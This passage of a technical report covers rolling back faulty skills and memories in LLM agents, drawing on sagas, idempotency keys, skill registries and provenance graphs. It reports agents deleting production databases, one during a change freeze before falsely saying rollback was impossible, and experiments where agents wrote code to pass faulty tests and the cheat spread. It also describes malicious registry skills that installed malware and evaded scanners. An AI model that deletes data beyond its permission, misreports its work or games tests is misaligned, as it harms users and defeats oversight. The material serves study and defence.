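| 14 invoices marked as rejected | Withdrawable | Reopen them and check each one |
| Emails telling suppliers about the rejections | Compensable | Send corrections and apologise |
| Missed discount of $100 | Permanent | Accept the loss, or ask the supplier for a favour |

The supplier may agree to give the discount anyway. That moves the loss to the supplier, and the company has no right to it.

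The type can change while the company is deciding what to do. A supplier might respond to a rejection by sending the same bill again under a new number. If the accountant then reopens the original, the company may pay both, because the restored skill compares only invoice numbers. Duplicates like this led the agent to write the 30-day rule. Before approving the 14 invoices, the accountant should ask the suppliers whether they have reissued any of them.

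The accountant also has to find the 14 wrongly rejected invoices. One way is to run the restored check on all 120 invoices from the week, with email and changes to the accounts switched off, and list those that it accepts but the faulty version rejected. The list would also include any real duplicates that the faulty version caught but the restored check misses, so a person would still have to look at each invoice on it.

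Ding and colleagues suggest preparing for this by linking each external effect to the stored records that justified it. Someone who discovers a bad record then has a limited list of effects to correct.

### Two deleted databases

Recovering all the data an agent deleted may not undo the other effects of the deletion. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

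In TechRound's *Claude AI deleting company database*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says that rental customers arrived to collect cars before the bookings were restored, and staff could not match them with bookings. Restoring the bookings did not help customers who had already been to the counter.

An earlier incident is a warning against asking the agent whether a rollback will work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

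The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data, but accounts differ on how. Fortune reported that he did it manually, while he wrote in a post, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*, that "the rollback did work". He later told Fortune that the right response would have been to challenge the agent's account.

A Replit rollback discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, including changes to the database, according to company documentation quoted in The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. In response to the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which would keep an agent's experiments away from live data.

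Nothing in these accounts suggests that a faulty learned skill caused either deletion. They are useful here because they show the difference between recovering data and repairing the harm done while it was missing.

### Outputs that the agent reads again

An agent can also treat its own earlier output as evidence. Suppose the accountant has reverted the invoice skill and deleted the lesson "Supplier X double-bills" from memory. A month later, an employee asks the agent whether to renew Supplier X's contract. The agent searches the company's shared folder and finds its own weekly report, with a count of five duplicate invoices. Unless someone has corrected the report, nothing in it shows that the count came from a rule the company has withdrawn, so the agent may store the lesson again.

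The report may remain influential as it ages. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because a search ranks it higher. A report about Supplier X's duplicates would probably match a question about Supplier X's billing more closely than ordinary paid invoices would.

People can unintentionally make the problem worse. If the purchasing manager quoted the report in an email, the agent may find two documents that seem to agree, although both come from the same mistake.

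Deleting the report would keep the agent from finding it, but people who had read it would get no explanation. A correction serves both the agent and those readers. It should replace the false line, because a search may return only that passage, without a notice at the top of the file.

### What earlier systems did

Engineers faced the problem of external effects long before LLM agents, in programs that recover from crashes. Such a program saves checkpoints as it runs and restarts from one after a failure. If it paid out money after its last checkpoint, it restarts with no record of the payment.

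Elnozahy and colleagues describe the resulting requirement, known as the output commit problem. Before a system sends any output to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. It can save a checkpoint before each output, or log every input and chance event so that it can replay its work up to the same point.

This keeps a program's records consistent with what it has already sent, but it does not help a company that wants to abandon a wrong decision. Brown and Patterson note that recovery systems based on such logs do not allow a rollback past the point where output has left the system. Under that rule, the accountant could not restore the invoice agent to any moment before its latest email.

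#### Sagas

Database researchers took a different approach, which accepts that some steps have already taken effect. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a transaction that runs long enough to hold up others into a series of smaller ones, called a saga. The database system guarantees that it will either finish every transaction in the saga or run compensating transactions to amend the part that was done.

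In the usual arrangement, each step $T_i$ has its own compensation $C_i$. If the saga stops after step $k$, the compensations run in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

For example, an agent might order a laptop, book its delivery and then find that the department has no money left. It cancels the delivery first and then the laptop, because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Ding and colleagues describe SagaLLM, a system that applies the same idea to LLM agents.

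Compensation may not return everything to its original state. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, a guide for software designers, adds that each compensation has to suit its application and may fail partway. The guide therefore recommends steps that are safe to repeat. Otherwise, retrying a refund that has already gone through could pay the customer twice.

The company must also keep the information it needs to compensate for the agent's actions. If the agent's memory holds the only list of suppliers it emailed, restoring last week's memory erases that list, so the accountant should export the list first.

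#### The undoable email store

Brown and Patterson's email server let its operator roll back past the point where people had seen the output, because it recorded what they had seen. When it replayed users' actions after a repair, it compared the results with the recorded originals, including message text and folder lists.

If a repair changed or removed a message that a user had already seen, the system put a note in the user's mailbox explaining and apologising for the change. For example, an operator could fix a spam filter, and the repaired filter could then remove a message the user had read. The system left no note about changes that nobody could have noticed, since most of them were improvements the repair was meant to make.

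The server also gave operators time to correct mistakes. When it could not deliver a message, it immediately notified the sender that the attempt had failed but that it would keep trying. It typically waited four hours before sending a final failure notice. If the operator fixed the fault in that time, the server could deliver the message normally.

The invoice company could similarly tell suppliers that an invoice is under review and send the rejection later. If the 14 rejections were spread evenly over the week, a 48-hour hold would have let the accountant stop about four of them. With a hold of more than a week, the accountant could have stopped them all, but every justified rejection would also have been delayed. Railway uses a 48-hour delay for deletions, and Tom's Hardware reported that Railway extended the policy after the PocketOS incident.

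Brown and Patterson did not try to unsend email that had already gone out over the internet, which they called users' most challenging problem.

### How restoring an agent can repeat an action

Reverting only the invoice skill leaves the agent's record of past payments intact. Restoring the whole agent may erase that record, and the agent may then pay the same bill again.

Many payment services guard against repeated requests with an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the result, and if another request arrives with the same key, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. This works for ordinary programs, which can resend exactly the same request. After a restore, an LLM agent writes the request again and may make up a new key, in which case the service would treat it as a new payment.

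The ten repeated actions in the ACRFence tests happened this way. Zheng and colleagues used Claude Code's own checkpoints, with the model Qwen3-32B, and simulated services that included a bank with duplicate detection. In ten other runs without a restore, the agent never repeated the action. The comparison is small, but it is clear evidence that the restore caused the repeats.

Restoring an agent can also bring back an approval that it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. If the agent is then restored to the moment of approval, it has the approval but no record of using it. The simulated service accepted a second use in both attempts when it checked only that the approval was genuine, but rejected every reuse when it kept its own list of used approvals.

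Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, and none of the frameworks guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

#### Why the order of saving does not solve it

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made an agent built with the LangGraph framework pay an invoice twice. The agent saved its state after a user approved the invoice. It then paid, but a failure prevented it from saving the result. When it resumed from the saved state, it paid again under the same approval.

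Recording a payment before making it may not be enough to prevent errors after recovery. Wu and colleagues tested recording before and after the action on 96 workflows, interrupting each workflow between the two steps. They counted a failure if the recovered agent repeated an action that had already happened or skipped one that had not.

| Type of action | Workflows | Failures when the agent acted first | Failures when it recorded first |
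|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| Total | 96 | 90 | 93 |

If an agent is interrupted between making a payment and recording it, it may pay twice, or may never pay if it records the payment first. The failure rates are high because the researchers placed every interruption between these two steps. In ordinary use, most interruptions would happen at other times.

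In a larger test, Wu and colleagues ran 347 ordinary tasks on each of five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs, and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 40 runs (2.3%), the restored agent had no record of some of the run's external effects. Most of the tasks dealt with local files, databases or simulated environments, and few did anything lasting through an outside service, so the rate would probably be higher for an agent that pays bills and sends emails all day.

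An unrecorded effect may cause the agent to lose track of something it created rather than repeat an action. In one of the paper's examples, an agent requests a new password-like credential for a cloud service, but a failure occurs before it records which one it received. After the restore, it requests another and manages only that one, so the first credential stays active and unmonitored.

The outside world may also have changed since the snapshot. In 198 of the 1,735 runs (11%), the restored state depended on something outside the agent that had changed. For example, if the company restored the invoice agent's memory from a week earlier, the agent could lose a supplier's new bank details and send a payment to the old account.

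### Preventing repeated actions

The most useful precaution is to record external effects in a log that a rollback does not erase. The harness can log each action before taking it and add the result afterwards. If a restored agent finds a payment with no logged result, the harness can check the payment service's records before trying again. This covers cases where the payment was made but its result was not logged, provided the service's records show whether it went through.

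The harness, rather than the model, should also create the idempotency keys. It can build each key from facts that stay the same on a retry, such as the supplier, the invoice number and the type of action. The service has to keep the keys long enough, because keys discarded after a day offer no protection when the company restores a snapshot from the week before.

Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible system, also called ACRFence, which sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible action. After a restore, a language model compares each new request with the log. If the request means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result without repeating the action. If the request differs in substance, the system blocks it until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the agent's history. The system also warns the agent before it tries to reuse an approval.

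This would suit a rollback meant to change the agent's decisions. If the restored invoice agent tried to pay a bill the company had already paid, it would get the old receipt. If it tried to approve one of the 14 rejected invoices, the request would conflict with the logged rejection, and a person could decide what to do.

Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the failures but did not build ACRFence for their evaluation, so the proposal is untested. They also warn that the model comparing requests could misjudge them. The model is supposed to ignore details that change from run to run, such as request numbers, and focus on those that reflect intent, such as the amount and recipient. Suppliers with standing orders would be a hard case, because two valid payments for the same weekly delivery have the same amount and recipient. If the model overlooked the invoice numbers, it would treat the second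 payment as a repeat of the first, as the 30-day rule did.

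## Copies held by other agents and by people

The company can stop its own agent from repeating a payment or writing a faulty rule again. It has less control over other people's agents, such as the other team's agent, which still has the 30-day rule.

### Reference, copy and imitation

How far a revert reaches depends on how the other agent got the rule.

- Reference. Both agents load the same shared file. After someone reverts it, each agent gets the restored text the next time it loads the skill, although sessions already under way may still hold the faulty text.
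- Copy. The other team has its own file, and reverting the original does nothing to it. Someone has to find the copy and revert that too.
- Imitation. The other agent never had the skill. It read the first agent's decisions, saw rejections of invoices with the same supplier and amount, and started rejecting such invoices itself. It has no skill file to revert.

The same software may let agents share one installed skill or keep separate copies. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users extend with skills from a public registry called ClawHub. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, a user can install a skill in a shared directory or in one agent's own workspace. Reverting the shared version does not change a copy in a workspace.

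OpenClaw also lets users attach an exact revision of a skill from their personal library to a session. If the owner later removes the skill from the library, the session keeps that revision, so a reference fixed to one version behaves much like a copy.

A reference that always follows the latest version passes on new faults as quickly as repairs. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a ClawHub skill that compared financial products using data it fetched from a website each time it ran. The publisher could change the agent's recommendations at any time without editing the skill. Restoring an older version of the skill would not have helped if that version fetched the same data.

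### How common copies are

Public registries and code repositories hold more than two million skills. These skills spread largely through copying and usually lack version histories, lists of dependencies and records of where they came from. When an author fixes a skill, nobody has a list of the copies that need the same fix.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, built a program to find likely copies. It splits each SKILL.md file into metadata, prose and code, then measures how similar two skills are in each part. It also compares their full text and their structure, such as the number of code blocks. A formula combines the results:

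$$P(\text{clone}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of eight similarity measures, $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weight the program learned for each, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Three of the eight measures are products, such as metadata similarity times prose similarity, so the result reflects matches that occur together. This helps the program detect a copy after someone has moved all the code into other files.

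On a test set, the program found 139 of 150 true clone pairs and wrongly flagged 7 of 150 pairs that were not clones. The researchers ran it on 137,470 skills from one registry, counting only pairs with a clone probability of at least 0.80. Of these skills, 66.8% had at least one clone. In 95.3% of the 1.06 million clone pairs, the two skills had different authors, so the author of one usually could not revert the other.

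Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but this explains only part of the result. Without the ten largest accounts, 56.1% of skills still had a clone. A larger uncertainty is whether similar skills were copied, since two people can independently write similar instructions for the same task.

Estimates of exact copying also differ widely. Zhu and colleagues classed 14.6% of the skills they studied as exact duplicates. Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Skills Are Not Islands*, downloaded 1.43 million skills from the same registry and found that only 0.52% had identical hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. The two teams may have collected or counted the files differently.

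Copies are hard to trace partly because they lose information about where they came from. Jia and colleagues cite a Claude Code community discussion in which a user reported that skills submitted to a collection become snapshots without their original repository, path or version. Whoever installs the snapshot then has no easy way to learn that the original has changed. The user did not measure this, but the downloaded skills had similar gaps. Only 20% stated a version, and 59% shared a name with at least one other skill, usually one with different contents.

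Copies of harmful skills can remain available after people have identified the originals. Jia and colleagues found copies of clawhub1 and clawbhub, two known malicious skills, in an unrelated public repository. Other skills that depend on that repository could load the copies.

A clone search only identifies files to inspect. When Zhu and colleagues traced 22 skills that installed password-stealing software, most of the close matches contained the same legitimate instructions without the malicious part. Only three of the clone links had kept it. A search for copies of the invoice skill would probably also find versions that never had the 30-day rule, so deleting every match would destroy sound work.

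### What removal from a registry does

In early 2026, attackers uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to ClawHub. Many were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or video summarisers, with instructions to install a "prerequisite" that was malware. The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. Later accounts put its size at about 800 or 1,184 skills, depending on what was counted.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counted | Number |
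|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) | Early February | Malicious skills among the 2,857 then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy's *ClawHavoc* | 5 February | Malicious packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi's update | 16 February | Malicious skills found as ClawHub grew to over 10,700 | 824 |

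The highest count came before Koi's update, so growth in the registry does not explain the difference. Antiy, another security company, counted packages that were no longer in the registry. The 824 also covers more than one campaign, since six of the first 341 skills Koi counted used other methods.

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the total of 1,184 as roughly 20% of the registry, and *SkillLite* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same share for "over 800". Koi's own figures give a lower share, about 12% at first and 8% two weeks later.

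ClawHub's operators removed most of the malicious skills within days. Removal stops new users from finding and installing a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the registry can hold, hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, and any of these actions can make it unavailable for public installation. OpenClaw also blocks users from installing or updating to a community release that ClawHub has marked as malicious.

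People who have installed the skill have to uninstall it themselves with a separate command. Antiy therefore advised users to check their recent downloads, delete malicious skills and change the passwords and access keys for their OpenClaw accounts. Deleting the skill could still leave malware running, because some skills described by Unit 42 created scheduled jobs on the user's computer that kept contacting the attackers' server after the skill was deleted.

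The removal was also incomplete at first. When Antiy published its report, 60 packages from one uploader were still available and had 14,285 downloads between them. Unit 42 found five more malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. One evaded the scanners with 22 megabytes of padding, since many scanners skip very large files. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

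A single computer may hold several copies of a skill. By default, the skill tool from Chainguard, a software security company, removes only the copy in the current project. If another copy is installed for all projects, the tool prints a warning and leaves that copy in place, according to Chainguard's *chainctl skills uninstall*.

Ordinary software packages have the same problem. Developers often pin a project to an exact version of a package so that the project behaves the same on every computer. If the publisher withdraws that version from a registry such as npm or PyPI, anyone who has already installed it or saved a copy can keep using it. References to the package may also remain after it is withdrawn. Jia and colleagues found a public skill that still referred to postmark-mcp, a program for connecting agents to an email service, after researchers had exposed the program as malicious.

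Not specifying a package's version avoids being stuck on a withdrawn release, but anyone who installs the package gets the version available that day, which may be compromised.

### Recall notices, revocation lists and forced updates

A publisher or registry can try to reach existing copies by asking their owners to act, publishing a list of bad versions for software to check, or replacing the copies itself.

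A recall notice tells owners what is wrong and what to do. ClawHub doesn't normally publicise faults in its own service, but OpenClaw says it does when users need to protect themselves, for example by changing passwords or updating software. Notices work only if owners see them and recognise their copy. The accountant's notice should therefore describe the fault and not just name the file: "Look for any rule that rejects an invoice because an earlier one had the same supplier and amount." It should also ask the other team to check its past rejections.

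Software can check installed skills against a revocation list, as Koi's Clawdex does with a list of known malicious skills. OpenClaw has a command that checks an installed skill's version against the registry, but the user has to run it, and it reads the result of an earlier scan instead of starting a new one.

Such a list needs a reliable way to identify each skill. Names are poor identifiers because 59% of skills share a name with another skill. Hashes identify only exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash. Among skills with the same name that Zhu and colleagues grouped as clones, 97% of pairs differed in their text.

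A forced update replaces the copy without waiting for its owner to edit it. OpenClaw's update command normally leaves a skill alone if the user has changed it, but the "force" option overwrites those changes. If the other team had added sound exceptions for its own suppliers, a forced update would remove them along with the 30-day rule. The command also covers only skills that OpenClaw tracks through ClawHub, so it misses those installed from a local folder or directly from a code repository.

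| Kind of copy | Recall notice | Revocation list | Forced update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Works if the owner hears of it some other way | No new entries until the computer reconnects | No effect until the computer reconnects |
| Renamed | Works if the owner recognises the skill | A hash can match, a name cannot | Works only if the record of its source survives |
| Edited | Works if the notice describes the fault | A hash no longer matches | Skips the copy or overwrites the edits |
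| Owner refuses | No effect | The owner can ignore a warning | Works only where the publisher or employer controls the software |

Some owners have good reasons to refuse. The 30-day rule may suit the other team well if none of its suppliers has a standing order. The accountant can explain the risk and let that team decide. An employer can reasonably insist on removing malicious skills from the computers it manages, but a public registry doesn't control its users' machines.

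Automatic updates also require trust in whoever sends them. In ClawHavoc, 28 of the malicious skills posed as tools for updating other software.

### Behaviour learned from other agents

Agents that share a workspace can pick up a practice by reading each other's results, even if none of them copies a skill. People can do this too. A clerk who sees the invoice agent reject repeated amounts may start checking invoices the same way.

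The strongest evidence on agents comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments on cheating in programming tasks. Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The experiments used six commercial models and covered 20,111 agent sessions, counting each agent once per round.

Each task included one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code specially to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote such code, for example by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. In most experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, often with labels showing whether the system had accepted each submission.

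When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. The table shows how that rate changed depending on what agents saw in the record. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the record contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68%, against 96% without the line |
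| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

Marking the cheat as wrong reduced cheating, but many agents still cheated. Vaid suggests that accepting the cheat gives agents a kind of permission, and that the cheat also shows them a method that passes the test when every honest solution fails. Marking the cheat as wrong withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the method.

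In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code. A search for copied text would therefore have missed the spread.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no submission was marked as accepted. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Cheating spread on only one of the two programming problems, and every agent followed the rule on the other.

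Whether an agent copies the cheat also depends on the model. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. A company that suspects a fault in a skill should therefore tell other agents before the skill's results enter their shared records as approved work.

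Vaid also tested the effect of restarting agents, giving them a new problem and an empty record. Among agents that continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Ending the conversation removed most of the difference, even though the notes remained.

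For the invoice company, this suggests correcting the shared log of decisions and then restarting the agents that have read it. Reverting the first agent's skill would do neither. But the evidence is indirect, because Vaid studied forbidden shortcuts in code, not mistaken rules that agents followed in good faith. Vaid also did not test whether deleting a cheat from the record stops it from spreading, which would be the closest equivalent to a rollback. The experiments also did not show whether the habit would last if an accepted cheat entered a long-term shared memory or a later model's training data.

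## Tracking dependencies: how far a rollback has to reach

After reverting the invoice skill, the accountant has to decide which other stored items to check. A search for similar text can miss a lesson such as "Supplier X double-bills". A record of which items the agent derived from which others would link the rule to that lesson, but only if the harness kept the record while the agent was working.

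### The invoice agent's provenance graph

In a provenance graph, each stored item is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every item the agent made from it. An item's parents are the items whose arrows point to it. Its ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. An item from outside, such as a supplier's email, is a source and has no parents.

The closure of a reverted item is that item plus everything that has it as an ancestor. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, write this for a set $\Phi$ of items:

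$$\mathrm{Cl}(\Phi) = \Phi \cup \{o : \mathrm{Anc}(o) \cap \Phi \neq \emptyset\}$$

Here $\mathrm{Anc}(o)$ is the set of item $o$'s ancestors, so $o$ belongs to the closure if any of its ancestors is in $\Phi$.

The invoice agent's graph has these arrows:

- The missed duplicate leads to the 30-day rule.
- The rule leads to the 14 wrong rejections.
- The rejections of Supplier X's invoices lead to the lesson "Supplier X double-bills" and to the weekly report.
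- The lesson leads to the skill that holds payments to suppliers that double-bill.
- All 14 rejections lead to the cash forecast.

The closure of the rule contains everything on this list except the missed duplicate, a real event that the company should remember. It also contains records of the real duplicates that the rule caught. Because some of its items will be sound, the accountant should treat the closure as a list of items to check.

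An operator can also follow the arrows backwards. If someone first notices that the agent is holding a payment to Supplier X, the operator can trace that payment to the lesson, then to the rejections and finally to the rule.

### Kinds of dependence

Items can relate to a reverted skill in different ways, and each calls for a different check.

| Relation to the invoice skill | Example | What to do after the revert |
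|---|---|---|
| Calls it | A month-end skill tells the agent to run the invoice skill | Keep the text, but recheck its results from the faulty week |
| Uses its output | The cash-forecast skill reads the list of accepted invoices | Correct the list and run the forecast again |
| The agent wrote it with the skill in view | "Supplier X double-bills" | Check whether it still holds without the rule |
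| Only resembles it | An employee separately wrote a skill to catch repeated expense claims | Leave it out of the rollback, though it may have a similar fault |

A similarity search would probably rank the expenses skill above the lesson about Supplier X, although only the lesson depends on the faulty rule.

Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system for AI programs recorded the reasons for each belief. When a reason failed, the system withdrew the beliefs that depended on it, unless another valid reason still supported them. Similarly, if Supplier X did bill twice last year, the agent may have reason for some caution even without the 30-day rule.

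Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply this idea to agents' memories. In their example, an agent has a memory about a hotel, a claim based on that memory and a booking decision that used the claim. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, the system marks the memory as superseded, the claim as needing verification and the decision as historical. It keeps all the text so the agent can still answer questions about the past. A closely related memory stays active because it did not depend on the outdated one.

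The researchers name two possible errors in a rollback: over-invalidation, which withdraws something that was still valid, and under-invalidation, which leaves something in force that has lost its support. In a test with 300 questions, the system gave 3 wrong answers when it passed changes along the links and 11 when it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers supplied the links themselves, so the test doesn't show whether a system could work them out from ordinary text.

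### Links between skills

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, describe a system that maintains a library of skills. It records what each skill needs before it can run, what it does, what it produces, how to check the product and how the skill is known to fail. From these descriptions it draws four types of link:

- Dependency. One skill's product meets part of another's needs.
- Compatibility. One skill's output is the type of data that another accepts.
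- Redundancy. Two skills have the same needs and the same products.
- Alternative. Two skills pursue the same goal by different means.

Two skills can have a dependency link without a compatibility link. For example, the cash forecast may need the invoice skill's list but be unable to read its format. In that case, the system adds a converter between them.

The system can also pass warnings along dependency links. It updates each skill's risk score from the skill's own faults and from the riskiest skill it depends on:

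$$R^{(t+1)}(s) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\mathrm{loc}}(s) + \alpha \max_{s' \in \mathrm{Parents}(s)} R^{(t)}(s')$$

$R_{\mathrm{loc}}(s)$ is the risk from the skill's own record, and $\alpha$ sets how much risk the skill inherits. Suppose the forecast skill's own risk is 0.1, the invoice skill's current score is 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The forecast skill's new score is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45$, so the operator would know to look at it even though nothing is wrong with its text. In tests on simulated household tasks, switching this feature off lowered the success rate only from 79.5% to 79.0%. Song and colleagues explain that the planner did not yet use the extra checks that the scores triggered.

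These links are of limited use for a rollback because they show which skills could work together, whether or not they ever did. *Graph-of-Skills* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly adds a dependency link whenever one skill's outputs overlap enough with another's inputs. Such a rule might link the invoice skill to every skill that accepts a list of invoices, but it would not link the invoice skill to the lesson about Supplier X. An operator also needs a log of which skills ran and what they read.

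When SkillOps retires a skill, it also deletes the skill's links. The operator should save them first, because they show which other skills to check.

Links find skills that similarity search misses. Liu and colleagues tested ways of choosing skills from a large library for technical tasks. Similarity search found skills that sounded like the task but often missed the file readers and setup tools those skills needed. With all three models, agents did worse with similarity search than with the whole library, and best when the system followed links from a matching skill back to its prerequisites. Following links mainly the other way, from a skill to the skills that use its results, lowered average reward by 9.1 points, more than removing the links altogether. A rollback has to follow links that second way to find the skills that depend on the reverted one.

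#### What public skills depend on

Jia and colleagues downloaded 1.43 million public skills and wrote a program to find the dependencies in each skill's header, instructions and code. The program's results agreed closely with human labels on 500 skills.

| What the skill directly depends on | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Another skill | 8.92% |
| A software package | 15.48% |
| An outside service | 22.25% |
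| At least one of these | 36.60% |

Only 1.40% of skills had a header field that could list dependencies. In the others, dependencies were in ordinary sentences, installation commands or code. An agent may be able to follow an instruction such as "use the invoice checker first", but it doesn't identify which skill the author meant, because most skills share a name with another.

Skills also depend on many packages they don't list, because a skill that relies on another inherits that skill's packages. Of the cases in which a skill depended on a package from npm, a registry for JavaScript, 71.87% were inherited this way. For PyPI, a registry for Python, the figure was 73.33%. In an extreme case, a web-design skill listed three other skills and no packages, but those three brought in 1,754 packages. The typical skill with dependencies inherits far fewer.

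Skills can also depend on each other in a loop. Of the skills with dependencies, 30.41% had a loop somewhere among their dependencies, and one collection about storing Bitcoin contained 140 skills that refer to one another. An operator who reverts one skill in a loop needs to check every other skill in it. A provenance graph of memories has no loops, because an agent can only make an item from items that already exist.

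### Lockfiles and dependencies that appear late

Programmers track dependencies with a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every component an installation uses, including components that other components need. If the operator restores a skill along with its lockfile, the skill gets the same component versions it had before, provided they are still available.

Lockfiles differ in what they record. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) contrasts a lockfile that holds only hashes, which show whether a component has changed, with one that also records the version the installer chose, the version limits it had to respect and the findings of a security analysis. Jia and colleagues would add each component's source repository and path, because names are so unreliable.

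A lockfile lists what one skill relies on. To find out which skills rely on the invoice skill, the accountant would have to search every other skill's lockfile, and would miss any skill without one.

Some dependencies aren't known when the lockfile is written. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that an agent loads a skill in stages, so the skill's full set of dependencies may not exist until it runs. A script may fetch a package then, or an instruction may send the agent to another skill.

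In one example, a user approves a payment skill that relies on version 2.1 of a bank-transfer skill. Nothing pins that version, so by the time the payment skill runs, it gets version 2.2, which sends the money to someone else. The payment skill's own files and signature are unchanged. Reverting the payment skill would not help, because its older version would also call version 2.2 of the bank-transfer skill.

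Zhu and Wang also examined 549 skills published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 526 that came with extra files, only 21 named all of them in SKILL.md. Sixty-seven skills linked to files outside their own folder, so a copy of the folder would leave those files out. None of the 549 had a header field for dependencies. These counts don't show which files an agent loads, because it can use files that SKILL.md doesn't name and may never open some that it does.

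Zhu and Wang propose a system, ClosureBound, that works out the full set of dependencies just before each consequential action and blocks the action if the set differs from what the user approved. The "closure" in its name covers everything a skill relies on, which is the opposite direction from the closure used here. In 32 unsafe test cases, checking dependencies only when the skill loaded let 20 actions through, while the full check stopped them all. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to test particular checks, so the counts aren't estimates of how often such failures happen.

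The list of dependencies at the moment of action is the useful part for a rollback. If the harness saves it for every run, the operator can later tell which helper versions each of the 120 invoice decisions used.

### Two rules for recording a memory's parents

Memories need a different kind of record, because no file lists what a summary came from. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules that a harness could follow when a model writes a memory.

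- The sound rule counts everything in the writer's context as a parent, including new messages, recent conversation and any older memories the system retrieved.
- The attributed rule counts only the items that seem to have mattered. In their tests, these were the three items closest in meaning to the new memory.

Following the sound rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, because the harness only has to log what went into the prompt. *MAP-Graph* (2026) describes a similar rule for memory that several agents share, in which each new memory inherits the identifiers of the memories and sources the agent could see.

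#### Why the sound rule is safe

Ameur and colleagues prove that the sound rule captures everything a source could have influenced. They treat a new memory $d$ as the result of a function:

$$d = W(\mathrm{context}, \theta, \omega)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\omega$ for the randomness in its choice of words. The lemma states that if the sources are also independent of one another, everything outside the closure of a source $s$ is independent of what $s$ contained.

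The proof is by induction on the order in which the items appeared. Every source other than $s$ is independent of $s$ by assumption. A memory outside the closure has no parent inside it, since any memory with a parent in the closure is also in the closure. The writer's context therefore held only earlier items already shown to be independent of $s$, so the new memory is independent of $s$ too.

The attributed rule has no such guarantee. A model can copy a detail from an item that the rule didn't pick.

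#### Erasing a closure with keys

Their system, LinEra, uses the graph to erase secrets from an encrypted memory store. It computes the key to each derived memory from its parents' keys:

$$k_o = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S, t_o)\big)$$

HKDF is a standard function for making keys, $p_1$ to $p_m$ are the parents, and the last term is computed from the store's master secret $S$ and the item's label $t_o$. A source has no parents, so its key is that term alone.

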